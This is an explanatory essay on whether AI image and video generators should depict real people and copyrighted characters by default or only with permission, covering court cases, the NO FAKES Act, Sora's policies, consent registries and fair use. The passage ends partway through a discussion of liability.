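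In March 2011 Judge Denny Chin rejected the proposed settlement in *Authors Guild v. Google*. He reasoned that a copyright owner may do nothing and still keep the right to exclude others. Under the settlement, an owner who did nothing would lose that right, even for future uses well beyond the scanning at issue in the lawsuit. He found it "incongruous with the purpose of the copyright laws" to make owners come forward when Google had copied their books without asking. About 6,800 class members had opted out, which he considered an extremely high number. He thought an opt-in settlement would meet many of the objections and urged the parties to consider one.

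The Japanese publishers similarly argue that only the owner can give permission, that silence is not permission, and that anyone who wants to use a work must ask first.

But Chin was ruling on a settlement and had not yet decided whether Google needed permission. In 2013 he held that it didn't, because scanning the books for search and showing short snippets was fair use, a lawful exception to copyright. An appeals court agreed in 2015. His 2011 reasoning therefore covers who must come forward when the law requires permission, but it doesn't settle which uses require permission. A generated SpongeBob clip is harder to excuse than a snippet, because the viewer gets the character itself rather than a short excerpt that helps them find a book. The 6,800 opt-outs are also ambiguous. That is a lot for a class action, but the class covered the owners of millions of books, and nearly all of them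 said nothing.

### Consent that people sign away

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has long warned that a right to control one's identity can end up belonging to someone else. In *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012), she argued against letting people transfer the right completely, because the new owner could control how the person appears in public, even against their wishes. For example, an unknown actor might sign a standard contract that lets a studio license replicas of her, and a generator could then add her to its list of permitted subjects. A social network could do much the same by adding a clause to its terms of service.

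Unions answer that they can bargain over what consent means. SAG-AFTRA has negotiated contract language that requires informed consent to specific uses, safe storage of performers' data and explicit limits on what a replica may do. That helps the union's members, who number more than 160,000 according to The Next Web, but does little for a fitness influencer or a catalogue model without a union contract.

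Supporters can also reply that opt-out has the same weakness, since a contract can just as easily make somebody promise not to object. Rothman's point is then an objection to easily obtained consent under either default. It weakens the argument from personal control more than the others, because that argument depends on the person having made the choice herself. To keep that argument, supporters have to insist that permission be specific and revocable, as CAA did when it asked Meta to let artists impose restrictions and monitor use.

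### Owners nobody can find

When a work's owner cannot be traced, there is nobody to ask, so an opt-in rule prevents the work's use without protecting anyone who knows of the use or cares about it.

Chin faced this problem with out-of-print books. He thought Congress, not a private deal between interested parties, should decide who looks after works without a traceable owner. Other countries have set up similar schemes. Since 2014, Britain's Intellectual Property Office has licensed such works to applicants who search diligently for the owner and pay a fee, which the office holds in case the owner turns up. Applicants still have to ask permission, but a public body decides on the missing owner's behalf. This suits a museum that wants to publish one photograph, but hardly anyone will run a diligent search for a ten-second clip. A company could search once on behalf of all its users, though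 it would have little reason to do so for a character that few of them request.

### A veto for the people under criticism

Under an opt-in default, the people and companies with the most reason to refuse permission are often those whom others have the most reason to criticize. A senator could block an unflattering video of herself, and an oil company could block a video of its mascot wading through a spill.

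Supporters usually reply that permission rules can have exceptions. The Japanese publishers themselves wanted to respect users' creativity and playfulness, which they regarded as part of internet culture. Critics can also use real footage, drawings and plain words, so a generator's refusal does not silence them. That argument gets weaker as more people use generators to joke and make their points. Companies applying the exceptions will also tend to block videos, because wrongly allowing one may lead to a lawsuit, while wrongly blocking a satire loses them at most an annoyed user.

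In its October memo, SAG-AFTRA asked for "affirmative, informed consent" for any use of anyone's likeness or creative work, with no exception for satire or news. Unless the union narrows that demand, the rule it proposes would let a senator block satire or news that depicts her.

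## The case for allowing depictions unless someone objects

Most defenders of opt-out start from the objection that an opt-in rule would let a senator block satire of herself by never answering an email asking for permission, but they don't all want the same thing. At OpenAI, Joanne Jang defended a company policy that let people object. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) mostly argue about legislation, and many think that even a legal right to have a realistic depiction removed gives objectors too much power. The Organization for Transformative Works, which defends fan fiction and fan art, has signed their letters.

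EFF doesn't favour opt-out everywhere. Thorin Klosowski of EFF wanted an opt-in setting for Muse Image. The two positions are compatible if governments shouldn't give people vetoes over speech and companies shouldn't make their customers' photos available without permission.

### Speech that needs no permission elsewhere

Biographers, cartoonists and reporters don't need their subjects' consent. In *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018), the California Court of Appeal applied this principle to television. The actress Olivia de Havilland had sued FX because it didn't ask her permission before portraying her in *Feud*, a drama about the film stars Bette Davis and Joan Crawford. Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland for under 17 of the show's 392 minutes.

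The trial judge let Olivia de Havilland's case against FX go ahead, partly because FX had tried to make its portrayal of her as real as possible. The appeal judges reversed that decision, pointing out that under the trial judge's reasoning, the more accurately a film showed real people, the easier it would be to sue over. They wrote that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history" and cannot veto the portrayal.

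EFF, the Organization for Transformative Works and the Motion Picture Association filed arguments in the case supporting FX, while SAG-AFTRA supported de Havilland. The Motion Picture Association later told OpenAI to stop infringement on Sora. The studios want to portray real people freely and to control their own characters, which is consistent as long as a life story isn't property in the way a character is.

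The ruling supports opt-out less than it seems to. Viewers knew they were watching Zeta-Jones play de Havilland, whereas a generated video can use de Havilland's own face and voice. It also limits what courts may punish, but doesn't require any company to make an image.

### A prime minister in a lifeboat

Suppose a ferry company collapses after the government promised to save it. A user asks for a picture of the prime minister rowing away from a sinking ferry while the passengers wave. A newspaper cartoonist could draw this for the morning edition without telling anyone.

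Under an opt-in default, the generator refuses to depict the prime minister until the prime minister's office agrees. If the office responds, it will probably allow pictures of handshakes and hospital visits and forbid unflattering ones, such as the prime minister in a lifeboat. The generator would then produce only flattering pictures of the most powerful person in the country, which is arguably worse for public debate than producing none.

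Under an opt-out default, users can depict a prime minister only until the prime minister's office objects. OpenAI's opt-out list let a prime minister block depictions with one request, which gave them the same power as an opt-in rule. The free-speech argument therefore supports opt-out only until someone objects. Taken to its conclusion, it calls for a category of satire that the subject can't stop. Jang acknowledged that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted are hard to separate, but she still left the decision to that person. A public list might at least embarrass politicians who joined it.

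Realism is the main reason to hesitate. BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025) argued that a photorealistic picture can mislead readers who would recognise a drawn cartoon as satire. A company could meet much of that objection by drawing the lifeboat in a cartoon style or labelling the picture clearly. Either change would keep the joke without requiring the prime minister's permission.

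### Deciding who matters

A rule that protects only public figures requires someone to decide whether a town mayor or a teenager whose dance went viral counts as one. Jang thought that people who work at AI labs "should not be the arbiters" of what others may create, and she applied the same reasoning to deciding who counts as a public figure. Simon Willison, in a note on *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, said this point resonated with him, and that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, he felt San Francisco's cultural values were being pushed on the whole world.

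But opt-in doesn't require ranking people either, because a system that refuses to depict anyone who hasn't agreed treats the mayor, the dancer and the film star alike. Jang's objection works against OpenAI's older filters, which singled out public figures. To support opt-out, she also has to claim that the refused pictures would have been worth making.

OpenAI also continued to decide whom to protect, and it kept stricter rules for minors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT still blocked artists' names in prompts but allowed the styles of studios, so that fans could make creative work. This gave illustrators who worked under their own names more protection than those whose drawings appeared under a studio's name.

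### The pictures nobody gets to make

Jang also defends small pleasures. Her team often wondered whether people really needed better memes, given that someone could use them to hurt others. She came to think the question was badly framed, because it requires people to justify an everyday benefit against a hypothetical worst case. She mentioned the phrase "invisible graveyards" for the pictures that refusals prevent, though she found it too morbid.

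Nobody can count the pictures that an opt-in rule would prevent, but some evidence suggests that people want to make more pictures. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from October 2025, Altman recalled that over 30% of Sora's active users had made videos in the first few days. The interviewer compared this with the old rule of thumb that about 1% of people online create things. Sora's earliest users had joined an invitation-only app, so they were probably keener than most. Altman's figure also covers every kind of video, and users could still make many of them under a rule against depicting SpongeBob without Paramount's agreement.

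Getting permission also tends to cost more than a joke is worth. De Havilland's expert valued FX's use of her identity at $1.38 million to $2.1 million, or at least $84,000 for each minute Zeta-Jones was on screen. No one making a birthday video will start that negotiation, so people who would have agreed for free are never asked, and an opt-in default treats them as if they had refused. Casey LaLonde, Joan Crawford's grandson, was one such person. A child actor played him in *Feud* without his consent or any payment to him, and he called seeing it "a wonderful surprise". He was a witness for FX, and his reaction proves little about everyone else, but many owners of characters have long left unlicensed fan art alone.

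### A raccoon without an owner

Suppose a fan wants to give her brother a drawing of a crime-solving raccoon from a 1965 newspaper comic strip that shows him investigating a theft in her home town. The newspaper has closed, the artist died without a will, and nobody knows who owns the character.

Under a strict opt-in default, she can't have the drawing until the US copyright expires at the end of 2060, which deprives her brother of a present without benefiting any owner. Under opt-out, she gets it today. If the artist's niece later turns up with proof of ownership, she can have the raccoon blocked, and the birthday card will have done her almost no harm. The niece would have more reason to complain if a stranger had spent those years selling raccoon T-shirts. The default doesn't change the law, so she would keep whatever copyright claims she had.

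This is probably the best case for opt-out. But a company can't tell whether an owner is untraceable or just hasn't replied without searching for them. If it allows depictions of every silent owner's characters so that users can depict the raccoon, it also allows depictions of characters by a web-comic artist who is alive, findable and unaware of the product.

The opt-in rule may be less harsh in practice too. A system that checks requests against a catalogue of known characters won't find this raccoon, so it will draw him as if the fan had invented him. It would refuse only if it blocked every named character without an entry, as Sony AI's proposed consent registry would.

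### Seeing a use before judging it

Altman has also argued that people can't judge a new kind of depiction in the abstract. According to *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025), he told reporters that people responded differently once they were "actually seeing the thing", and that video felt less like still images than they had expected. He told Stratechery that far more owners had contacted him hoping to benefit from Sora than to keep out of it, though most wanted tighter limits than they would need for pictures. He predicted that within about a year, owners would complain that OpenAI used their characters too little.

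Altman admitted that he had "a biased sample", since owners who want a deal are the most likely to call the chief executive. Later that month the 17 Japanese companies, which had also seen Sora, asked OpenAI to get permission first. His prediction could not be tested over a full year, because OpenAI announced Sora's closure the following March. Disney's licensing deal gives his view some support, but it came after he had promised owners opt-in control.

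People do learn what they want by trying a product. Altman was surprised by the mixed feelings of users who had recorded their own likenesses for Sora. Many changed their minds about letting everyone use their likenesses, or were happy to appear so long as they weren't shown saying offensive things. OpenAI responded by letting them write instructions, such as one keeping them out of videos with political commentary. But all of these people had opted in, which suggests that a company can learn from volunteers. A studio could learn much the same from a private demonstration.

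Altman also claimed, more broadly, that society adapts to realistic fake video only by living with it, and that OpenAI had a short window before others released models without its safeguards. That may be a good reason to release a video generator, but it isn't a reason to depict people without asking them first, because videos of consenting people in impossible situations would teach viewers just as well not to trust what they see.

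### What civil-liberties groups fear from replica laws

The American argument centres on the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital copies of their face and voice. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a 2026 version, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

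The dispute over the NO FAKES Act centres on its exceptions for satire, news and history. *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, by the free-speech group FIRE, describes a hypothetical teacher who shows her class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. Under the 2025 version of the bill, the exception for historical works does not apply if viewers might falsely think the person really took part. The video is meant to be convincing, so FIRE thinks the teacher could owe thousands of dollars.

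The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the 2026 list of exceptions is closed, and that satire must be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest. The subject of a hostile video will say that it fails both tests. Senator Peter Welch argued that the bill was needed to stop an AI advert attacking Becca Balint, a member of Congress from his state, because the advert "was not satire".

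Enforcement worries these groups even more than the definitions do. Under the bill, a person could send a platform a notice, and the platform would have to remove the video and filter out further copies. A platform could owe as much as $750,000 per work for wrongly keeping a video up, but would lose little by wrongly removing one. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and eight other organizations called the likely result a "heckler's veto", in which one objector can silence a speaker. Their example was an AI video that Donald Trump posted during the 2024 campaign, which showed Kamala Harris addressing an arena in front of a hammer and sickle. They conceded that reasonable people could disagree about whether the law would protect the video, but thought a platform facing penalties would remove it rather than wait to find out.

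EFF (2025) told online creators that filtering software cannot judge from context whether a post is lawful. The Library Copyright Alliance (2025) warned that a library might shut down its community website to avoid liability for what visitors upload. Authors Alliance complained in *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) that wrongly accused authors would have to go to court to restore their work. The 2026 version of the bill partly addresses this by letting users file a notarized counter-notice, but the platform may still decline to restore the video.

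According to TV Technology's *Broadcasters Back NO FAKES Act*, broadcasters' associations in all 50 states support the 2026 bill. Broadcasters have lawyers who can argue that a report is genuine news, but EFF said in June 2025 that the people it worries about "cannot afford to litigate the question".

The groups' warnings are predictions about a bill that hasn't taken effect, and the groups chose examples that support their case. But the argument about incentives is sound, and a company that faced such penalties for what its generator made would drift towards opt-in whatever its stated policy. The argument doesn't settle which default a company should choose when no such law applies to it.

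### Effort, money and silence

One objection to opt-out is that a generator can make thousands of pictures in the afternoon it takes to draw one. BGR made a version of this objection when it noted that people who could draw satirical cartoons had never needed ChatGPT. Supporters of opt-out can reply that a joke is still protected when it is easy to make, and that people who can't draw may also want to satirize politicians.

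That addresses fairness but not volume. Fan art used to take effort, which limited how much of it a studio had to tolerate, and a studio may be willing to ignore ten thousand drawings but not ten million videos. A company could cap how many depictions of one subject it makes, or limit where users can post them. Altman told Stratechery that much of Sora's use consisted of people making memes for about three friends. Private clips are a smaller threat to owners than a public feed, although friends can forward them.

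The objection that a paid service is different from a fan is harder to answer. The judges in de Havilland's case held that earning money from expressive work doesn't reduce its protection, which helps a satirist who sells cartoons. OpenAI is in a different position because it charges for a model that can already draw SpongeBob. In CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley expected many of the cartoon-character videos to infringe copyright. Altman's proposal to share revenue would address the unfairness of profiting from someone else's character, but only for owners who had joined. The objection is weaker for prime ministers, who don't normally make a living by licensing their faces.

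Finally, people can't object to a system they haven't heard of. A few weeks after ChatGPT's new image rules, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. BGR asked where the opt-out list was and how to join it. If politicians with press offices didn't know about the system, people without them are unlikely to.

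Companies can partly address this by advertising the opt-out and notifying people when someone depicts them, which Meta didn't do. But to notify a stranger whose photo a user uploads, the company would have to identify the stranger, which most people would find more alarming than the picture. One reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. Her post doesn't address them separately, and the arguments from satire, news and history hardly apply to them.

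### Winning an audience before bargaining

Critics suspect a simpler motive, which is to attract users at once with everyone's favourite characters and then negotiate with the owners from a stronger position once the product is popular. *Forgiveness Before Permission* described OpenAI as habitually releasing products first and dealing with ethical complaints later. Individuals and estates had to search the internet for misuse of their likenesses.

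The events at Sora fit this pattern. Sherwood News (2025) reported that the app spent its first weekend at the top of the App Store while users made videos of copyrighted characters, and by then Altman was already proposing to share revenue with the owners. OpenAI can't easily claim that it didn't know whom to ask, because Altman told Stratechery that the company had spoken to many rights-holders before launch.

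Altman rejected the comparison with "move fast and break things" both times interviewers raised it. He said Sora had grown faster than OpenAI expected, and that people pay attention to OpenAI's technology only after its release. Competition may also have played a part. The Decoder linked ChatGPT's looser image rules to pressure from xAI, whose Grok 3 had almost no restrictions on images. None of this proves that OpenAI had a plan, and the company did give way within three days.

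Opt-out creates this incentive whatever Altman intended, because a company keeps the users and publicity it gained before the first objection, even if it then honours every objection promptly. The company could remove much of that advantage by deleting videos made before an owner objected and paying the owner for that period. Altman's revenue plan covered only owners who wanted their characters in Sora.

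Depictions of popular people can also attract large audiences when those people consent. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul, an investor in OpenAI, let anyone use his likeness, and the resulting videos passed a billion views in six days.

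## The case for different defaults for different people, characters and uses

Most arguments for either default work best for a particular kind of subject. Opt-in seems right for an ordinary person with a public Instagram account, while opt-out seems right for a picture of a prime minister in a lifeboat. Someone who finds both examples convincing may conclude that different people need different defaults.

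One proposal is for companies to sort subjects into groups and give each group its own default. Another is to let people attach conditions to their permission and check every request against those conditions. A third is to let anyone use a character for a fee, so owners would be paid but could not refuse.

### Private people and public figures

The best theoretical basis for different defaults comes from the law professors Post and Rothman. In *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020), they argued that American courts had made a mess of the right of publicity because it protects four different interests at once. A performer wants to keep the value of a performance, and a celebrity wants to keep the commercial value of a famous face. Anyone, famous or not, may want control over how they appear to others, or may want not to be degraded.

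Post and Rothman were writing about free-speech law rather than software settings, but the strength of their four interests varies greatly between the people a generator can depict. A dental nurse who has never been on television has no performance to protect and no endorsement income to lose. She stands to lose dignity and control over how she is depicted, and a later payment does little to restore either. The public gains almost nothing from being able to depict her, so an opt-in default gives up little. A senator's dignity matters as much as the nurse's, but voters have a claim to mock him, which favours letting users depict him in satire without his permission.

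It is hard to separate public figures from private people. A man who sees a plane crash and gives one television interview is newsworthy for a week, and only in connection with the crash. A careful rule would allow a cartoon about the interview and block a video of him drunk at a wedding, but applying it would require knowing why he is famous and judging whether each request is relevant to that. Ten years later he is a private person again, and somebody would have to reclassify him.

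The US Copyright Office avoided this problem by ignoring fame. Its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called for a federal right against digital replicas. Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report* explains that the right would cover everyone, "regardless of their level of fame", but only against replicas that viewers could take for the actual person. A company that copied this approach would refuse to make a convincing fake of the senator or the nurse without permission, but would draw a cartoon of either. Software can probably judge realism more easily than fame, but the rule would block photorealistic satire unless it included an exception.

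Sorting by use is harder still. Post and Rothman divide speech into public discourse, commercial speech and commodities, which presumably include a mug with a senator's face on it. A sensible default might allow public discourse without permission and refuse the other two. But the same clip can be posted as a joke and later used as an advert, and the generator makes it before anyone knows how it will be used. To apply this default, the company would have to ask users what they plan to do with the clip or control where it goes.

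### The recently dead and the long dead

A rule for depicting the dead depends on whose interests it protects, and one possibility is the dead person's own. People honour wills and burial wishes, and a video of a lifelong pacifist advertising rifles seems to wrong him even if he has no surviving relatives. On this view, a company should find out what the person wanted. Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left instructions restricting commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death. Few people have done anything similar, and their silence is even weaker evidence of their wishes than a living person's.

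According to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Copyright Office Calls for Congressional Action on Digital Replicas*, the Copyright Office wanted to protect working artists' livelihoods, living people's dignity and the public's security from fraud. It concluded that protection after death was "not necessary" for any of these. But it saw a reasonable argument for letting heirs control a persona that had commercial value at the time of death, and suggested limiting any such right to 20 years or less, perhaps with extensions if the heirs kept using the persona commercially.

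Under that concession, a film star's heirs would have a claim, but the parents of a teenager killed in a car crash would not, because nobody was paying for her image. Yet a fake video of her talking would hurt them at least as much. If grief is the reason to protect the recently dead, an opt-in default that lets close family decide makes sense for all of them, famous or not.

The case for letting a family veto depictions of a dead relative weakens as the years pass. Bloomgarden (2013) found the right of publicity for historical and political figures "Weakly Justified, at Best", with little moral support and largely illusory economic benefits. One economic argument is that people work harder at becoming famous if their heirs can profit, but Martin Luther King Jr. would very likely have given just as many speeches without that prospect. Bloomgarden wrote before anyone with a phone could make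 a convincing video of King, and the public now has more reason to fear fakes of historical events. That is a reason to label the videos, though, whether or not King's family approves of them.

Martin Luther King Jr. is the hard case for a rule that separates the recently dead from historical figures. He died in 1968, so a 20-year term of protection would have expired long ago, but his daughter Bernice is alive and objected to AI videos of him. A company could instead protect the dead for as long as they have a living spouse or child, which would cover King but not Abraham Lincoln. It would then need to know which relatives are alive and whose wishes to follow. Even a very well-documented family may disagree, as King's did when his estate sued Bernice in 2014 over his Nobel medal and his Bible. State laws already set different cutoffs.

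### Characters, and the actors inside them

Rothman has argued that the right over one's likeness is closer to privacy than to intellectual property, as Lemley (2019) explains in a review of her book. The Copyright Office similarly recommended that people be able to license their digital replicas for five to ten years at a time, but never sell the right outright (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas* (2024)). Nobody suggests such limits for characters like Spider-Man, which studios buy and sell and which have no dignity to protect.

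An unwanted depiction of a character mostly costs its owner money or damages a brand, and payment can make up for much of that. This makes opt-out easier to defend for characters than for faces, and OpenAI's three launch rules for Sora 2 roughly followed this pattern. But Hutiri and colleagues point out that copyright works on an opt-in basis. Owners stand to lose less than private people, but that doesn't give a company the right to use their characters.

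Some characters also use a real person's face or voice. Walter White has Bryan Cranston's face. Homer Simpson is animated but has the voice of the actor Dan Castellaneta, so a silent clip of Homer and a talking one could fall under different rules. The simplest solution is to apply the stricter default whenever a real face or voice would appear. That protects the actor, but it also lets the actor block uses of a character that somebody else owns.

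### Checking each request against conditions

Sorting still gives everyone in a group the same default, even though people in the same group want different things. Hutiri and colleagues would let each rights-holder set conditions and have software check them when a user makes a request. All of them work for Sony AI, and the Sony group owns one of the three largest record companies and a Hollywood studio, so it would collect many of the resulting payments. The paper proposes a design and works through an example, but doesn't test a working system.

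In the design, an AI agent first splits the user's request into the starting material, such as a photo or song; the change the user wants, such as a different style or voice; and the quality, audience and purpose, such as "for an Instagram post". The agent then separates general references, like "anime", from references to a particular person or work, because only the latter have somebody who can give permission.

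In the request for "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice, the song is the starting material and her voice is the change. Grimes's entry in the consent registry lets users start with her voice and combine it with their own work, but it doesn't let them use her voice to change something else. That is enough to reject the request, so the system doesn't have to consider that the song has no entry.

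If the same user uploaded lyrics and a recording of her own, the system would approve the request, generate the song, record that it had done so, credit Grimes and make her eligible for payment. Grimes's conditions come from a real pilot she ran with CreateSafe and TuneCore. Rights-holders could also set an end date, change their minds, and see reports of who had asked about them. Unlike a blocklist, this system would let Grimes get songs from her fans that she is happy to have, without allowing everything else.

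The design is weaker outside music. Hutiri and colleagues treat a photo the user supplies as new creative input and assume consent for it. That is reasonable for a tune the user wrote, but a photo of a coworker also depicts the coworker, who may not have consented. Unless the system treats her as a particular person with her own entry, the private people with the most to lose would get the least protection. The workflow also has no step for parody, so a rights-holder's conditions would apply even to uses the law allows without permission.

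General requests are also a problem because nobody can consent on behalf of a whole genre or artistic era. Hutiri and colleagues suggest steering users who make such requests towards particular artists who have consented. Someone who asked for "a sad soul song" would then get a recommendation for an artist before any music.

### The Human Consent Registry

A public registry now exists, though it is much simpler. The nonprofit RSL Media, which the actor Cate Blanchett co-founded, launched the Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament in June 2026, according to Stanciuc's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026). According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness*, people in the United States and the European Union can enter their name, profession and a website or social media account, then choose whether AI systems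 may use their identity freely, only on certain terms, or not at all. AI companies can look up the answer.

The registry began with identity, meaning a person's name, image, voice and movement, and RSL Media planned to add creative works, characters and trademarks (AI Magazine). The group has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation because, according to its website, *Protect Human Creativity*, it is "not a licensing organization" and wanted a name that didn't suggest otherwise.

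Nobody can enforce a registry entry directly. The law firm Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) explains that companies take part voluntarily and that the registry gives people no new right to sue. If a company ignores a refusal, the person has to rely on existing law, such as a state right of publicity, and can use the entry as evidence of the refusal. Venable suggests that the NO FAKES Act might make that evidence more useful, because a court could treat failure to check the registry as knowing disregard of a federal right. The bill had not become law as of June 2026.

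Blanchett conceded at the launch that "a registry will not solve all the problems overnight," but said it could later help regulators prove that a company had ignored someone's wishes (Henning's *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament*). Henning notes that the EU already requires companies to respect a refusal to let creative work train AI. A registry entry covering a novel may therefore carry more weight there than one covering a face.

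None of the three settings covers people who haven't registered, so a company that checks the registry still needs a default. Hutiri and colleagues treat a missing entry as a refusal. Another company could treat it as permission, depict people who had never heard of Blanchett's project, and still truthfully claim to honour every entry.

### Payment instead of a veto

Collective licensing in music offers a model for replacing permission with payment. A bar that plays records buys a licence from a society such as ASCAP instead of contacting each songwriter. The society represents many songwriters and divides the fees among them using data on what gets played. A similar society for character owners could sell OpenAI one licence covering all its members' characters and divide the fees according to how often users generated each one.

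Membership is voluntary, so the scheme doesn't cover owners who never joined. Nordic countries address this with extended collective licensing. When a society represents enough owners in a field, the law can extend its licence to non-members, who can claim a share of the fees and can usually withdraw their work. In effect this is an opt-out default with payment. Under it, the fan who wants a drawing of the ownerless raccoon would get one, and the society could set money aside for the artist's niece.

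A compulsory licence removes the rights holder's veto. Once a song is out on record in the United States, anyone may release a cover version without the songwriter's permission by paying a rate that government-appointed judges set, about 13 cents a copy for a short song. The equivalent for characters would let users make clips of SpongeBob whether or not Paramount agreed, and OpenAI would owe Paramount a fixed sum for each clip. Someone would have to decide whether OpenAI should pay as much for a clip made for three friends as for one with a million views.

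Most of the proposals for AI have concerned training. Sweden's music society Stim began offering AI companies a collective licence in September 2025. India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence for training that December, while the US Copyright Office had advised earlier in the year that voluntary deals should have time to develop. According to a guide on the UBC Wiki, the RSL Collective, a sister organization to Blanchett's, lets website owners pool their rights and collects royalties for them. In *Written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament, it recommended machine-readable licensing terms over "blanket opt-outs". These schemes would need considerable changes to cover a generated picture of a character.

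Compulsory licences would work badly for real people's likenesses. A stranger could buy a video of a dental nurse for a few cents, even if she objected. Payment compensates people for the commercial value of their identity, but hers has none, and payment would not protect her dignity or her control over how she is depicted.

Even with characters, some owners want control more than money. The cartoonist Bill Watterson refused for decades to license *Calvin and Hobbes* toys, and a compulsory licence would have let companies make them without his consent. The American compulsory licence for cover songs offers a limited safeguard, since a cover may not change the song's basic melody or fundamental character. A similar rule for characters would presumably block SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform, but it is less clear whether it would block SpongeBob smoking a cigarette.

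### Small owners, judgement calls and ignored entries

All of these schemes are more complicated than a single default, and large owners handle complexity best. Paramount's lawyers can write separate terms for every character, while a web-comic artist may not know that the form exists. Hutiri and colleagues accept that their system could mostly reward artists who are already famous, because users ask for them by name. Having to choose a registry adds to the work. RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes* describes an older registry, HAND ID, for people who want to license their likenesses and animated characters. Venable also warns that employers could demand broad AI permissions as a condition of work, in which case an unknown actor could lose the control that "allowed with terms" is meant to give.

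The reply is that a free form is better than nothing for people who can't afford a lawyer, and the Copyright Office's limit of five to ten years would at least stop a bad contract from lasting forever. If silence means refusal, an artist who never finds the form loses some income but keeps control of her work, whereas she would lose both if silence meant permission.

Another objection is that applying many conditions takes judgment. "Nothing degrading" and "satire is fine" are easy to write, but a generator has only seconds to apply them. A reviewer of Post and Rothman's article, writing on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, points out that context matters especially for harm to control and dignity. Post and Rothman say they are not offering a mechanical algorithm. Defenders of conditions can reply that many useful ones are matters of fact. "Only with the user's own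 song", "not after 2027" and "no adverts" need little interpretation, and the Grimes example works because her condition is factual. A company could enforce the factual conditions automatically and leave the rest to people who review complaints, although by then the video has been made.

The most serious objection is that companies may not check the registries. Website owners have had a comparable system since 1994, when they began using a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away from some or all of a site. Studies that Hutiri and colleagues cite found that programs comply less as the instructions get stricter, that many rarely check the file, and that some disguise themselves as programs with more access. Researchers also found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in one image-and-text dataset. According to the UBC guide, no major AI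 company had committed to RSL's licensing terms for websites.

A public image generator is easier to hold to account than an anonymous scraper. Anyone can register a refusal, ask the generator for a picture of themselves, and publish the result. Venable expects the threat of embarrassment to persuade responsible companies to take part. That threat won't affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because no company checks those requests under any of these schemes.

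## What the law already requires

No law requires companies to check the Human Consent Registry, but copyright and likeness laws apply whether or not they do. For characters, the default in most countries is that an owner who says nothing has not given permission. For real people, the rules vary much more by country and often depend on whether somebody used the picture to sell something. Most of these laws apply when somebody publishes a picture, and few regulate generating it.

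### Why characters usually need permission

A US copyright owner doesn't have to do anything to keep the right to refuse permission, as Judge Chin noted in the Google Books case. Paramount would not have lost that right by ignoring OpenAI's opt-out form for Sora. Someone who copies by honest mistake still infringes, although a court may award less money.

Copyright protects only some characters. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about a mechanic who sold replica Batmobiles, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. SpongeBob easily meets this test, unlike a fisherman who walks through one scene.

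The law gives Paramount and a web-comic artist the same opt-in default, but only Paramount can easily enforce it. An American owner must register a work before suing. An owner who registers only after the copying began usually can't claim statutory damages, which run from $750 to $150,000 per work and don't require proof of loss. Paramount registers its works, but a web-comic artist often hasn't, and may find that no lawyer will take the case.

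### What fair use leaves open

Judges decide fair use case by case. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* lists the four factors they weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. The second factor weighs against copying a cartoon because cartoons are creative rather than factual. A clip that shows the whole character has probably taken what courts call the "heart" of the work.

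The purpose factor has been harder for AI generators to satisfy since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. Adding something new is no longer enough to satisfy it if the new work is commercial and serves much the same purpose as the original. For example, a clip of SpongeBob riding a bicycle may be new, but it serves much the same purpose as the show because people watch both for the same reason.

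Parody has a stronger fair use claim because a parodist has to borrow from the thing being mocked. A video in which SpongeBob complains about Paramount's merchandising has a decent claim, but one that uses SpongeBob to mock a senator has a weaker claim because the joke could have used another character. The Supreme Court has asked for more justification in such cases since 1994.

It is also unclear whose purpose counts. The fan may want the clip to joke with friends, while OpenAI is selling a service. In 1996 a federal appeals court refused to let a commercial copy shop rely on its student customers' educational purposes when it sold them course packs. Judges could treat a paid generator the same way, or decide that the user is making the clip.

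### Whether the company or the user made the clip

US courts generally hold someone directly liable only for copying caused by their own act. If a customer photocopies a novel in a library, the customer made the copy. This rule is hard to apply to an AI image generator. When a user types "SpongeBob on a bicycle", the company's model determines every line and colour, so the user's role is closer to commissioning an artist than to pressing a button on a copier.

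If the user is the copier, the copyright owner must rely on one of two theories to hold the company liable for the user's infringement. Vicarious liability applies when the company can control the infringement and profits directly from it. Contributory liability applies when the company helps someone infringe, though the Supreme Court has narrowed it considerably.

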